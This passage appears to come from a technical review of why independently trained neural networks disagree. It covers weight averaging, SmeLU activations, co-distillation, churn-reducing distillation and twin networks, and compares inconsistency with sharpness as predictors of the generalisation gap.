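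The Jensen-Shannon figures are best compared only within a row, because one is above the usual maximum of ln 2 and the scale must therefore be different. The improvement depends on when training stops. When Morales-Brotons and colleagues stopped at the highest validation accuracy instead of the lowest loss, the divergence on CIFAR-10 was higher with averaged weights than with SGD, although fewer predicted labels differed.

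For comparison, Morales-Brotons and colleagues cite Bhojanapalli and colleagues' results for co-distillation, which trains two networks together and encourages them to make the same predictions. For a 56-layer network, co-distillation reduced disagreement from 26.8% to 17.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 5.7% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10. The DER fell from 1.00 to 0.73 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.95 to 0.78 on CIFAR-10.

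Averaging and co-distillation look about equally effective at reducing disagreement. Co-distillation removed 36% of the disagreement on CIFAR-100 and 26% on CIFAR-10, while averaging removed between 15% and 43% on CIFAR-100 and 28% on CIFAR-10. Morales-Brotons and colleagues conclude that averaging outperforms co-distillation, and its final disagreement rates are mostly lower, but their networks also disagreed less before averaging. Co-distillation doubles the computation needed for training, while averaging adds almost none.

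### Flatness or less noise?

Averaging could make networks agree more because it finds flatter regions or because it cancels the random movement of SGD. Results on VGG-16 directly support the second explanation. Morales-Brotons and colleagues compared a shorter and a longer averaging window at the same stopping points, and disagreement fell from 22.1% with the shorter window to 20.1% with the longer one, although accuracy didn't improve.

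However, noise at the end of training can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary SGD also removes this noise by lowering the learning rate almost to zero. The weights then barely move, so averaging them gives nearly the same weights, and nearly the same predictions, as the last step. Yet SGD networks trained this way on CIFAR-100 still disagreed on 18.8% of pictures.

Averaging seems to help because it removes the noise while the learning rate is still high, so training can stop before the network learns accidental details of the training data. Different runs may apply those details to new pictures in different ways. Experiments with wrong labels support this explanation. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 40% of the training pictures, SGD networks disagreed on 38.0% of test pictures and averaged networks on 14.9%.

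In the same experiment, Morales-Brotons and colleagues compared the networks when each had fitted 90% of the correctly labelled training pictures. By then, the averaged network had fitted 28.8% of the wrong labels, and the SGD network had fitted 68.2%. Lowering the learning rate caused this overfitting, whereas further training at a constant rate didn't.

Stopping early isn't enough without averaging. On a similarly mislabelled version of CIFAR-10, SGD runs that stopped after 111 to 118 epochs disagreed on 23.3% of pictures, while averages taken after 109 to 124 epochs disagreed on 6.6%. Reducing noise and stopping earlier therefore both seem to matter, although these experiments don't completely separate their effects.

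Flatness may also contribute, but Morales-Brotons and colleagues didn't measure sharpness. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022), by Kaddour and colleagues, measured it for SAM and for stochastic weight averaging, which gives equal weight to several late checkpoints. SAM found flatter solutions than weight averaging, judging by the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and averaging the weights of a SAM run gave the flattest. But the SAM solutions could still lie close to sharp directions.

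If flatness alone determined disagreement, SAM should reduce it more than weight averaging does, and averaged SAM should reduce it most. To test this, one would train several seeds with each method, match their training losses, and measure sharpness and disagreement on the same networks. If weight averaging reduced disagreement more than SAM did, despite finding sharper solutions, flatness could not be the main cause.

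Weight averaging is less useful when the training data change too. Prastalo and Jablonka found that it didn't consistently reduce disagreement between two classifiers trained on different resamples, and the result was the same for all three train/test splits they tried. Averaging the weights of one run can cancel noise within it, but not the influence of examples that appear in only one of the two training sets.

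### Smoother activation functions

Changing a network's activation function, which determines how each neuron responds to its input, can also change the loss landscape. The ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Shamir, Lin and Coviello (2020), in *Smooth Activations and Reproducibility in Deep Networks*, argue that these jumps divide the weight space into many regions with separate minima, so small differences early in training can lead to different predictions.

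Their alternative, SmeLU, replaces the kink with a curve of half-width β:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le-\beta\\ \dfrac{(x+\beta)^2}{4\beta} & -\beta<x<\beta\\ x & x\ge\beta.\end{cases}$$

A small β gives almost the same function as ReLU, while a large one makes the neuron nearly linear over a wide range.

Shamir and colleagues trained 40 copies of each network on a public dataset of 45 million advertising records from the company Criteo, using different starting weights and data orders for each copy. The table shows the average relative prediction difference and the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random clicked advertisement above a random unclicked one.

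| Activation | AUC | Relative prediction difference |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.781 | 36.3% |
| SmeLU, β = 1 | 0.783 | 30.5% |
| SmeLU, β = 2.5 | 0.787 | 22.5% |
| Swish, best of five settings for AUC | 0.774 | 45.3% |
| Swish, best of five settings for consistency | 0.760 | 39.5% |

SmeLU made predictions more accurate and more consistent than ReLU did. Some of the gain probably came from avoiding poor runs, because the standard deviation of the AUC across runs fell from 0.014 with ReLU to 0.001 with SmeLU at β = 2.5. The ReLU networks therefore differed in quality as well as in their individual predictions.

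Swish is also smooth, but it did worse than ReLU on both measures, so a smooth activation function is not enough to make runs agree. But on a private advertising dataset, several smooth functions, including Swish, could give more accurate and more consistent predictions than ReLU, so the result depends on the data.

*Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* reports that SmeLU also reduced disagreement in Google's products. In one advertising system, predictions from two copies of a ReLU network differed by 17%. An ensemble of three networks reduced this to 12%, and a single SmeLU network reduced it to 7.5% while being no less accurate than the ensemble. In another system, the difference fell from 20% to 10%.

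The same paper describes two limits. If β is too large, the network becomes too nearly linear to separate likely clicks from unlikely ones. The improvement is also supposed to disappear if the copies start from very different weights or the training examples are shuffled too aggressively, because the landscape still has many minima. But the Criteo experiment used different random starting weights and a different shuffle for every run, and SmeLU still reduced the prediction difference by more than a third. The second limit may therefore depend on the dataset or on how different the starting points are.

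These results are only indirect evidence about flatness. Both papers illustrate the smoother landscape by plotting a network's output or loss as the inputs change, with its weights fixed at random values, whereas flatness concerns changes in the weights. Smoothness and flatness are also different properties. A narrow parabola, for example, is smooth but very sharp. SmeLU could make runs agree by removing kinks that send them in different directions, even if the minima they reach are no flatter.

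## Training methods that reduce disagreement directly

SAM, weight averaging and smooth activations reduce disagreement as a side effect. Other methods target it directly, so they can be used to test whether reducing disagreement makes networks generalise better. If it does, test error should fall too.

Reducing disagreement between networks does not necessarily reduce their error. When two networks disagree in a two-class task, exactly one of them is right, and a method that makes them agree can leave both with the right label or both with the wrong one. Suppose two networks each have 10% error and disagree on 10% of examples. If training makes them agree on a randomly chosen label for each of those examples, disagreement falls to zero but the error stays at 10%. The error falls only if they agree on the right label for more than half of those examples.

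### Keeping a new model close to the old one

The earliest of these methods, from Cormier and colleagues, alters the labels on which the new version of a model trains. With true labels y of +1 or −1 and an old model that gives example x the score f(x), the new label is

$$\tilde y=\begin{cases}\alpha f(x)+(1-\alpha)\,y & \text{if the old model was right}\\ \varepsilon y & \text{if it was wrong,}\end{cases}$$

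where α and ε lie between 0 and 1. A larger α ties the new model more closely to the old one, and a smaller ε weakens the pull towards correcting its mistakes.

Cormier and colleagues also prepare the first version for later updates. They train a chain of 30 models. Each is trained on a random 80% of the examples, with three to seven input features removed, and is pulled towards the model before it. They then train the model they launch as one further step in the chain, using all the data. They report more consistent predictions without reducing accuracy, though they warn, based on their analysis, that a high α can also raise the error rate.

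*Churn Reduction via Distillation* (Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler method, distillation, which trains one network on the output probabilities of another. The old model is the teacher, and each example gets the label λy + (1−λ)g(x), where y now puts probability 1 on the true class and g(x) is the old model's output.

They prove that this is close to minimising the loss under a limit on how far the new model may move from the old one. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the solution is λp(x) + (1−λ)g(x), where p(x) holds the true probabilities and g(x) the old model's predictions. The new model can therefore repeat the old model's mistakes. For example, if a picture is a cat with probability 0.8, the old model predicted 0.2, and λ is 0.4, the new model predicts 0.44, which is still below 0.5.

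The 2016 method has a different weakness, because it uses the old model's output only where the old model predicted the correct label. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and a perfect old model gives A its true probability of 0.7. This example adapts the method to probabilities, with α = 1 and no down-weighting of mistakes. In the 70% of cases labeled A, the new model trains on targets of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. In the other 30%, it trains on 0 and 1. The targets average 0.49 for A and 0.51 for B, so the new model picks B, the wrong class. With distillation from the same old model, the average target for A is 0.7 for any λ.

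In the experiments, each old model trained on 1,000 examples and each new one on those plus 1,000 more. The table shows how often the new model's label differed from the old one's, averaged over 100 trials. The last two columns show results for the setting with the least disagreement among those at least as accurate as retraining from scratch.

| Dataset | From scratch | 2016 method, adapted | Distillation |
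|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0% | 45.8% | 29.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 32.1% | 25.4% | 22.6% |
| Phishing websites | 4.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Brain recordings (EEG) | 48.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% |

The EEG row shows the most striking reduction in churn, but it is probably the least impressive as learning. The model trained to reduce churn differs from the old one on 2% of examples, so it can be at most two percentage points more accurate. Retraining from scratch changed nearly half the predictions and was no more accurate, so most of those changes were unnecessary.

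### Training two networks to agree

Bhojanapalli and colleagues wanted independent runs to agree without relying on an old model, which isn't always available. They start from the gap between a network's two highest class probabilities. Two networks can give an example different labels only if the absolute differences between their probabilities, summed over all classes, are at least as large as the smaller of their two gaps. Training can therefore reduce disagreement by widening the gaps or by bringing the networks' probabilities closer together.

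Entropy penalties make a network more confident by widening the gaps between its class probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, and training minimises (1−α) times the usual loss plus α times the average entropy. The penalty does nothing to make separate runs prefer the same class, so it reduces disagreement only slightly, from 15.2% to 14.9% on ImageNet.

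A variant that pushes the probabilities away from an even spread reduced label disagreement less and soft measures of disagreement more. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, surrogate churn, a soft measure, fell from 71% to 55%, while label disagreement fell only from 27.0% to 26.8% and error rose slightly. The penalty mostly changed the scale on which surrogate churn measures differences.

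Co-distillation works on the probabilities themselves:

1. Start two networks from different random weights and train them side by side.
2. At each step, add to their two losses a penalty for differing, which is β times the KL divergence between their outputs, taken in both directions.
3. Raise β gradually at the start of training.
4. Keep one network and discard the other.

The two networks in a pair will naturally agree, so Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared networks kept from separate pairs, which the loss does not connect. Agreement across pairs suggests that each pair has moved towards a common average of what single runs would predict.

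The next table compares ordinary training with co-distillation plus an entropy penalty. The last column is the share of all test examples to which two networks give the same wrong label, calculated from the disagreement on misclassified examples.

| Dataset | Error | Disagreement | Same wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 12.8% → 10.8% | 14.3% → 7.8% | 3.8% → 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% → 5.4% | 5.7% → 4.2% | 2.8% → 3.0% |
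| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% → 23.5% | 26.8% → 17.1% | 8.4% → 11.9% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% → 23.4% | 15.2% → 11.1% | 13.3% → 15.7% |
| iNaturalist | 39.0% → 38.9% | 27.0% → 21.0% | 17.8% → 22.5% |

Error fell along with disagreement, clearly on three datasets and barely on iNaturalist, but shared mistakes became more common on all five. Disagreement fell much faster than error because, of the examples on which the two networks had disagreed, both networks became right on some and wrong on many.

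Co-distillation also improved the calibration of single networks. On ImageNet, co-distillation alone reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.7 to 2.4 percentage points, while the entropy penalty alone raised it to 6.2. As with weight averaging, better calibration did not bring the disagreement rate closer to the error rate.

### Smoothing the labels

To keep runs from absorbing random label mistakes in different ways, Bahri and Jiang (2021), in *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn*, soften each label using the labels of similar examples:

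1. Train a first network in the usual way.
2. Represent each training example by that network's raw scores, and find its k nearest neighbours among the training examples.
3. Average the neighbours' labels.
4. Mix this average with the original label and with an even spread over all classes.
5. Train a new network on the mixed labels.

Ordinary label smoothing ignores the neighbours and mixes every label with the same uniform distribution over the classes. The label of a cat mislabelled as a dog stays mostly "dog", while the local version moves it towards "cat" if its neighbours are cats. Bahri and Jiang prove that, if the true class probabilities vary smoothly across examples, the average of the neighbours' labels approaches those probabilities as the dataset grows, at the best rate any estimator can achieve.

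Bahri and Jiang compared five runs per method on six tasks. On SVHN, local smoothing reduced disagreement from 14.6% to 11.0% and error from 13.4% to 11.0%. On clothing images, disagreement fell from 9.1% to 6.9% but error stayed at 11.1%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels, did better than local smoothing on both datasets, although its inventors designed it for other purposes. Bahri and Jiang picked each method's settings by test accuracy, which makes the tuned methods look slightly better than they are.

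Some of the weaker methods reduced disagreement but increased error. Ordinary label smoothing reduced disagreement on clothing images to 7.2% but raised error to 11.5%. On phishing websites, a penalty on the sum of the network's absolute outputs reduced disagreement from 2.3% to 1.5% but raised error from 3.7% to 4.6%.

### When the training data change too

In each of those two studies, all the retrained networks used the same training data. Chemists often have only a few hundred or a few thousand molecules, so the choice of molecules matters a great deal. Across nine chemistry tasks, Prastalo and Jablonka found in May 2026 that two networks trained on random resamples of the same data differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average and disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of their labels. Their classifier of drug-like molecules, listed below under enzyme inhibition, was typical.

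They tried several remedies. The table shows disagreement on four of the tasks, for one split into training and test data.

| Task | One network | Dropout averaging | Five networks, one resample | Five networks, five resamples | Twin networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 16.1% | 16.4% | 15.8% | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| Mutagenicity | 15.2% | 17.0% | 14.6% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Liver injury | 16.8% | 17.8% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 14.1% |
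| Heat stability | 21.8% | 20.1% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 7.7% |

Dropout averaging makes 20 predictions with different parts of one network switched off. It was no more reliable than the ensembles trained on a single resample. Bagging, which averages networks trained on separate resamples, cut disagreement by 40% to 54% on every task without reducing accuracy. However, bagging five networks takes five times the computation.

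Suppose the variance of a network's score is roughly the sum of a part V_d from the data and a part V_s from the seed. Averaging five networks trained on one resample leaves a variance of V_d + V_s/5, while averaging five networks, each trained on its own resample, leaves (V_d + V_s)/5. If most of the variance comes from the data, only averaging over resamples reduces it much.

The way the study measures disagreement also favors bagging. Every resample comes from the same fixed pool of molecules, so with enough resamples, any two bagged ensembles would converge on the same average over that pool, and measured disagreement would approach zero. Predictions would still change if a laboratory collected a fresh set of molecules. The figures therefore likely overstate how stable bagging is when trained on newly collected data and, to a lesser degree, how stable twin networks are.

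Prastalo and Jablonka propose twin networks, which differ from co-distillation only in that each network trains on its own resample of the pool. About 40% of the pool appears in both resamples. The final prediction averages the two networks, and the method takes about twice the compute of ordinary training. Disagreement fell by a median of 65%, and accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average.

That average includes a failure on the heat-stability task, where disagreement fell by almost two thirds but accuracy dropped by 7.1 points. Prastalo and Jablonka had set the weight of the agreement penalty to 300, the largest value that kept accuracy within two points on the enzyme task, and then used it everywhere. For a network that takes molecular graphs as input, this weight cut disagreement from 23.0% to 7.1% but also cut accuracy from 74% to 58%. For a pretrained chemistry model, it produced a classifier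 that always predicted the more common class on one task. Repeating the selection for each kind of network gave a weight of 10, which preserved accuracy and still reduced disagreement.

The graph network also shows that hard and soft measures of disagreement can respond very differently. At a weight of 100, the symmetric KL divergence between runs was almost 99% lower than in ordinary training, yet 16.4% of labels still changed. The probabilities had become nearly identical from run to run, but they were presumably so evenly split between classes that tiny differences decided the label.

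### What theory can guarantee

*Model Agreement via Anchoring* asks when two independently trained models must agree, even without a penalty that pushes them together. It considers models that predict a number, and measures disagreement D by the average squared difference between their predictions. Let MSE be a model's mean squared error and f̄ the average of models f₁ and f₂. Then

$$D(f_1,f_2)=2\big(\text{MSE}(f_1)+\text{MSE}(f_2)-2\,\text{MSE}(\bar f)\big).$$

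For instance, if the true value is 10 and the models predict 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, and the squared error of their average is 1. The formula gives 2 × (4 + 16 − 2 × 1) = 36, which equals (14 − 8)².

So two models can disagree a lot only if averaging them would reduce the error a lot. The average of two networks with n neurons is itself a network with 2n neurons. Let R_n be the lowest error that any network of size n can reach. If both models come within ε of it, then

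$$D\le 4\,(R_n-R_{2n}+\varepsilon).$$

If doubling the size would lower the best error only from 0.050 to 0.049, and both models are nearly optimal for their size, D is at most about 0.004. Error can't fall below zero, so repeated doubling can't keep lowering it by the same amount. If errors lie between 0 and 1, fewer than about ten doublings can each lower the best error by 0.1 or more.

The same argument applies to regression trees and to stacking, which fits a weighted combination of k separately trained models. For gradient boosting, which adds small models one at a time, disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps. The two models can agree even if their weights are completely different, so in principle they don't need to be in the same basin or in a flat one.

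The theorem's weak point is its assumption that training comes within ε of the best network of its size, which nobody can check for a large image classifier. Even when the squared difference between two networks' outputs is small, they can assign different labels to inputs near a decision threshold.

Even where the theorem applies, it does not establish whether the models are accurate. The paper states that "high accuracy is not needed for high agreement" and gives the example of stacks that draw their models from a large supply in which almost all are useless and a rare one is perfect. Small stacks will nearly always contain only useless models, so they will agree closely and all be wrong.

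### When agreement stops being evidence

Estimating test error from disagreement requires the disagreement-error ratio (DER) to stay roughly constant. The table lists cases where a training method changed the DER.

| Method and task | Error | Disagreement | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-distillation with entropy penalty, iNaturalist | 39.0% → 38.9% | 27.0% → 21.0% | 0.69 → 0.54 |
| Local label smoothing, clothing | 11.1% → 11.1% | 9.1% → 6.9% | 0.83 → 0.62 |
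| Output penalty, phishing | 3.7% → 4.6% | 2.3% → 1.5% | 0.61 → 0.32 |
| Twin networks, weight 10, bird photographs | 12.4% → 12.8% | 11.1% → 5.0% | 0.90 → 0.39 |
| Twin networks, weight 300, bird photographs | 12.4% → 38.2% | 11.1% → 3.5% | 0.90 → 0.09 |
| Every seed fixed, CIFAR-10 on ordinary processors | 8.3% → 8.2% | 8.0% → 0% | 0.95 → 0 |

Fixing every seed removes all disagreement and leaves the error almost unchanged. The strongly weighted twin networks' disagreement rate of 3.5% is more misleading because it looks like a real measurement, but it would underestimate the error by a factor of eleven.

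Co-distillation and bagging often improve accuracy, and Johnson and Zhang also got better test results by training for consistency. But comparing the error of such methods by their disagreement requires measuring the DER again, with labels, for each method and each penalty strength.

Lower disagreement can make errors harder to catch. Lockfisch and colleagues, whose medical networks sometimes agreed on a wrong diagnosis, recommend a small ensemble that abstains and refers the patient to a doctor when its members disagree. For chemistry, Prastalo and Jablonka similarly suggest training one extra network and reviewing the predictions most likely to flip. The most unstable 30% of predictions contained between 48% and 83% of all flips. They also warn that a model's stability doesn't show whether it is right.

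Suppose two networks each have 10% error on a two-class diagnosis and disagree on 10% of patients. Both are then wrong on 5% of patients. If the pair abstains when the networks disagree, 5.6% of its diagnoses are wrong. If co-distillation reduces disagreement to 6% and leaves each network's error at 10%, the pair abstains less often, but 7.4% of its diagnoses are wrong.

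## Disagreement and sharpness compared as predictors of the generalisation gap

Researchers have tested sharpness as a predictor of generalisation for much longer than they have tested disagreement, but the results for sharpness conflict. The strongest support for sharpness comes from Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and compared 40 measures that need no test data. They varied seven hyperparameters, such as learning rate, batch size and depth, and trained each network until its loss reached a fixed threshold.

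Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. A measure that reflected only a network's depth, and ordered equally deep networks at random, would still score 0.36. They therefore also compared networks that differed in a single hyperparameter and averaged the results over all seven hyperparameters. On this stricter test, the depth measure scores 0.11. Measures based on sharpness did best overall, while many based on the size of the weights ranked the networks in the wrong direction.

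Even the stricter score is an average, so it can hide cases where a measure fails. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from the same collection. Each one always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested larger and newer models. They used adaptive sharpness, so rescaled weights can't explain their results. The table shows how closely the models' ranking by sharpness matched their ranking by test error.

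| Models | What differed | Rank correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout and others | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP models, most fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length and others | No useful prediction on ImageNet, negative on three shifted test sets |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
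| 18-layer networks, CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation, mixup | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version of sharpness |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | The same | As low as −0.68 |

The BERT experiment is the closest to a test of retraining. The models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, but their error on one set of deliberately misleading pairs ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness barely predicted which seeds had produced the high-error models.

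Sharpness is an unreliable predictor partly because it mostly depends on the learning rate, with higher rates leading to flatter solutions. It therefore predicts well where high learning rates help, as they often do when training from scratch. But when fine-tuning CLIP, a high rate damages the pretrained features, and the flatter models do worse on unfamiliar images. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness predicted test error well among the 18-layer networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings, but not when they pooled networks with different settings.

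They also argue that no version of sharpness can be right for all data. In a simple linear network with suitably scaled weights, average-case sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of the model's coefficients, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. A model with coefficients 1, 0, 0, 0 is therefore flatter than one with ½, ½, ½, ½ by the average-case measure (1 against 2), but sharper by the worst-case measure (1 against ½). The average-case ranking is more useful if only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case ranking is more useful if all inputs matter about equally.

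The question was still open in 2025 and 2026. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new version of sharpness and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) builds on relative flatness, another measure that rescaling doesn't affect. *Flatness After All?* (Shoham and Mor-Yosef, 2025) replaces the size of the curvature with a "soft rank" of the Hessian, roughly a count of the sharp directions. It shows that the soft rank captures the expected generalisation gap for large samples if the model is calibrated and its errors and confidence are unrelated to certain derivatives of its output.

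Other papers have moved away from treating flatness as a general rule for predicting generalisation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* proposes interpreting sharpness through the complexity of the learned function. Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, derives bounds from entropy instead, on the grounds that flatness depends on how the weights are parameterised. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that few researchers have examined the link between flatness and generalisation for LoRA, a popular and efficient way to fine-tune language models.

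### A bound on the gap from differences between runs

Johnson and Zhang start from the randomness of training rather than the shape of the loss. Their theorem concerns the generalisation gap averaged over training sets and runs. In its simple form,

$$\text{gap}\le 2\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{D}\,I}{n}}.$$

- 𝒟 is inconsistency plus data instability. (It is not the disagreement rate D.) Inconsistency comes from the seed and data instability from the choice of training set, and measuring them needs no labels.
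- I is the mutual information between the final weights and the training set. For one training set, different seeds give a distribution of possible weights. I is the average KL divergence of that distribution from the one obtained by pooling all possible training sets, so it is high if the weights reveal a lot about which examples the network saw.
- n is the number of training examples.
- γ limits how fast the loss can change with the predicted probabilities. If the loss is 1 minus the probability of the right class, γ is 1.

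The proof compares each network with the average prediction over all seeds and all training sets. That average doesn't depend on any particular training set, so it has no expected gap, and any gap must come from how a network's predictions differ from it. Johnson and Zhang bound this difference in two steps, from the network to the average for its own training set (inconsistency) and from there to the overall average (data instability). The difference creates a gap only to the extent that it fits the training examples in particular, and the quantity I limits that extent.

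With the invented values γ = 1, n = 50,000, 𝒟 = 0.5 and I = 5,000, the bound on the gap is 0.45. Halving 𝒟 lowers the bound to 0.32, but only if I stays the same. If the change that halved 𝒟 also doubled I, the bound would stay at 0.45.

More randomness in training lowers I, because it spreads the weights over a wider range and makes them depend less on the particular training set, but it raises 𝒟, because the runs differ more. For a procedure that outputs its random starting weights, I and the gap are both zero, however much the runs differ. If every seed is fixed, each training set leads to one set of weights, so I becomes very large and the bound is useless. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that making runs agree by fixing the seed would improve generalisation.

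Flatness isn't a term in the bound. It might affect I, if runs scatter more widely within a wide basin and their weights contain less information about the data, but Johnson and Zhang don't pursue this.

The theorem's main weakness is that nobody can estimate I for a deep network with a reasonable amount of computation. The theorem shows that 𝒟 matters, but only experiments can test whether 𝒟 alone predicts the gap. The simple form also requires I to be at most nγ²𝒟 and the loss to lie between 0 and 1, but the experiments use cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. Johnson and Zhang state that a more complex analysis would remove the assumption of a bounded loss.

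### The runs must have settled

Johnson and Zhang estimated 𝒟 by training several networks on each of four disjoint sets, with 4,000 images per set for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 120,000 for ImageNet. They repeated this for many training procedures, which at first differed only in learning rate and training length.

When the learning rate was constant and the weights of each run were averaged, 𝒟 followed the generalisation gap closely on all three datasets. In some CIFAR runs, both rose during training and later fell.

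Without weight averaging, 𝒟 predicted the gap only among procedures with the same learning rate. When two procedures had the same gap, the one with the higher learning rate had the higher 𝒟, because its inconsistency was higher. Data instability hardly changed. At a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around the minimum, so the last few batches affect the final predictions, and larger steps increase this effect. Johnson and Zhang suggest that this late noise also lowers I, in which case a higher 𝒟 need not mean a larger gap.

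They concluded that 𝒟 is a useful predictor if all the procedures end with equally little noise, which either weight averaging or lowering the learning rate to zero can achieve. Under this condition, the relationship on CIFAR-10 also held across two architectures and different batch sizes, weight penalties, augmentation and learning-rate schedules. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet procedures were less varied. Most good training recipes meet the condition, but it rules out some tempting comparisons. For example, if someone adds weight averaging to a noisy procedure and inconsistency drops, much of the drop may come from the reduced noise and be no evidence of a change in the gap.

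Inconsistency alone predicted the gap about as well as 𝒟. Its τ with the gap was 0.83 on CIFAR-10, 0.80 on CIFAR-100 and 0.92 on ImageNet, compared with 0.84, 0.76 and 0.94 for 𝒟. Using inconsistency alone is convenient because measuring data instability requires splitting the training data into separate sets.

Leaving out data instability is safe only if it rises and falls with inconsistency, as it did when these procedures used weight averaging. A training method could lower inconsistency but raise data instability, as SAM might when the labels are noisy, and measuring inconsistency alone would then make the method look better than it is.

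### Disagreement when networks don't fit their training data

Johnson and Zhang also measured the ordinary disagreement rate on these networks. Earlier studies had found it close to test error for networks with almost no training errors. Here the two were nearly equal on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The ImageNet networks with averaged weights had test errors of about 40% or more but disagreed on less than 30% of examples.

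Incomplete training is a plausible explanation for ImageNet, where these networks got 25% of their training examples wrong on average. It is less plausible for CIFAR-100, where at least half of the networks had a training error of 0.1% or less. Weight averaging probably contributed, since Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that it reduces disagreement on CIFAR-100 much more than it reduces error.

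The appendix compares the disagreement rate and inconsistency directly. The table gives Kendall's τ for procedures that end with little noise. The generalisation gap is the difference in cross-entropy between test and training data.

| Predictor | Target | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | Gap | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Disagreement | Gap | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
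| Inconsistency | Test error | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 |
| Disagreement | Test error | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Inconsistency | Gap, low training loss only | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Disagreement | Gap, low training loss only | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Inconsistency predicts the generalisation gap, whereas disagreement predicts test error. The gap and test error can move in opposite directions when training stops before the network fits the training data perfectly. Suppose a short run has 40% training error and 45% test error, and a longer run has 10% training error and 41% test error. The longer run is the better classifier, but its gap is 31 points, compared with 5 for the short run. In one ImageNet experiment, inconsistency rose with the gap as training went on, while disagreement fell with test error and rose only near the end.

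This is why inconsistency is negatively correlated with test error on ImageNet. Using it to choose among those networks would have tended to pick slightly worse ones. Disagreement wasn't much help there either. Its τ was 0.25, only slightly above the 0.18 for the rule of thumb of favouring small batches, high learning rates, strong weight decay and augmentation.

Johnson and Zhang attribute the difference between the two measures to low confidence. If every network gives its chosen label a probability close to 1, the difference between two networks' probabilities on an example is close to zero when their labels match and close to its maximum when they don't. The disagreement rate then captures nearly all the information in the probabilities. Johnson and Zhang also prove a version of the theorem that uses squared absolute differences instead of KL divergences. For very confident networks,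 the inconsistency term in this version is about four times the disagreement rate, so the theorem indirectly covers disagreement.

Less confident networks can differ more without changing the labels they predict, and the ImageNet networks were trained on smoothed labels, which discourage confidence. The last two rows of the table support this explanation. Leaving out the networks with high training loss raised disagreement's correlation with the generalisation gap on ImageNet from 0.47 to 0.80.

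### Ten direct comparisons with sharpness

None of these experiments measured sharpness. To compare it with disagreement, Johnson and Zhang used ten combinations of network and task, most with full-size training sets. In nine of them, they trained networks with four objectives: the standard loss, the standard loss plus a penalty for inconsistency (co-distillation), SAM, and SAM plus the penalty. In the tenth, they combined different objectives for a teacher network and the student that learned from it. They trained four networks with each objective, and some cases included two SAM radii, so each case had 16 or 24 networks.

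Johnson and Zhang measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and by 1-sharpness, the rise in each training example's loss when the weights move a fixed distance in the worst direction for that example. They scaled all the quantities to a standard deviation of 1. For each network, they then fitted a straight line to the other networks and used it to predict that network's generalisation gap. The table shows the average prediction error. They consider a value near 1 very poor.

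| Task and network | Inconsistency | 1-sharpness | Largest eigenvalue | 1-sharpness, extra labels | Largest eigenvalue, extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, small transformer | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Food photographs, transformer | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Food photographs, MLP-Mixer | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
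| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Dog breeds, fine-tuned | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Car models, fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI), fine-tuned | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Questions and answers (QNLI), fine-tuned | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Food photographs, distillation | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
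| Average | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

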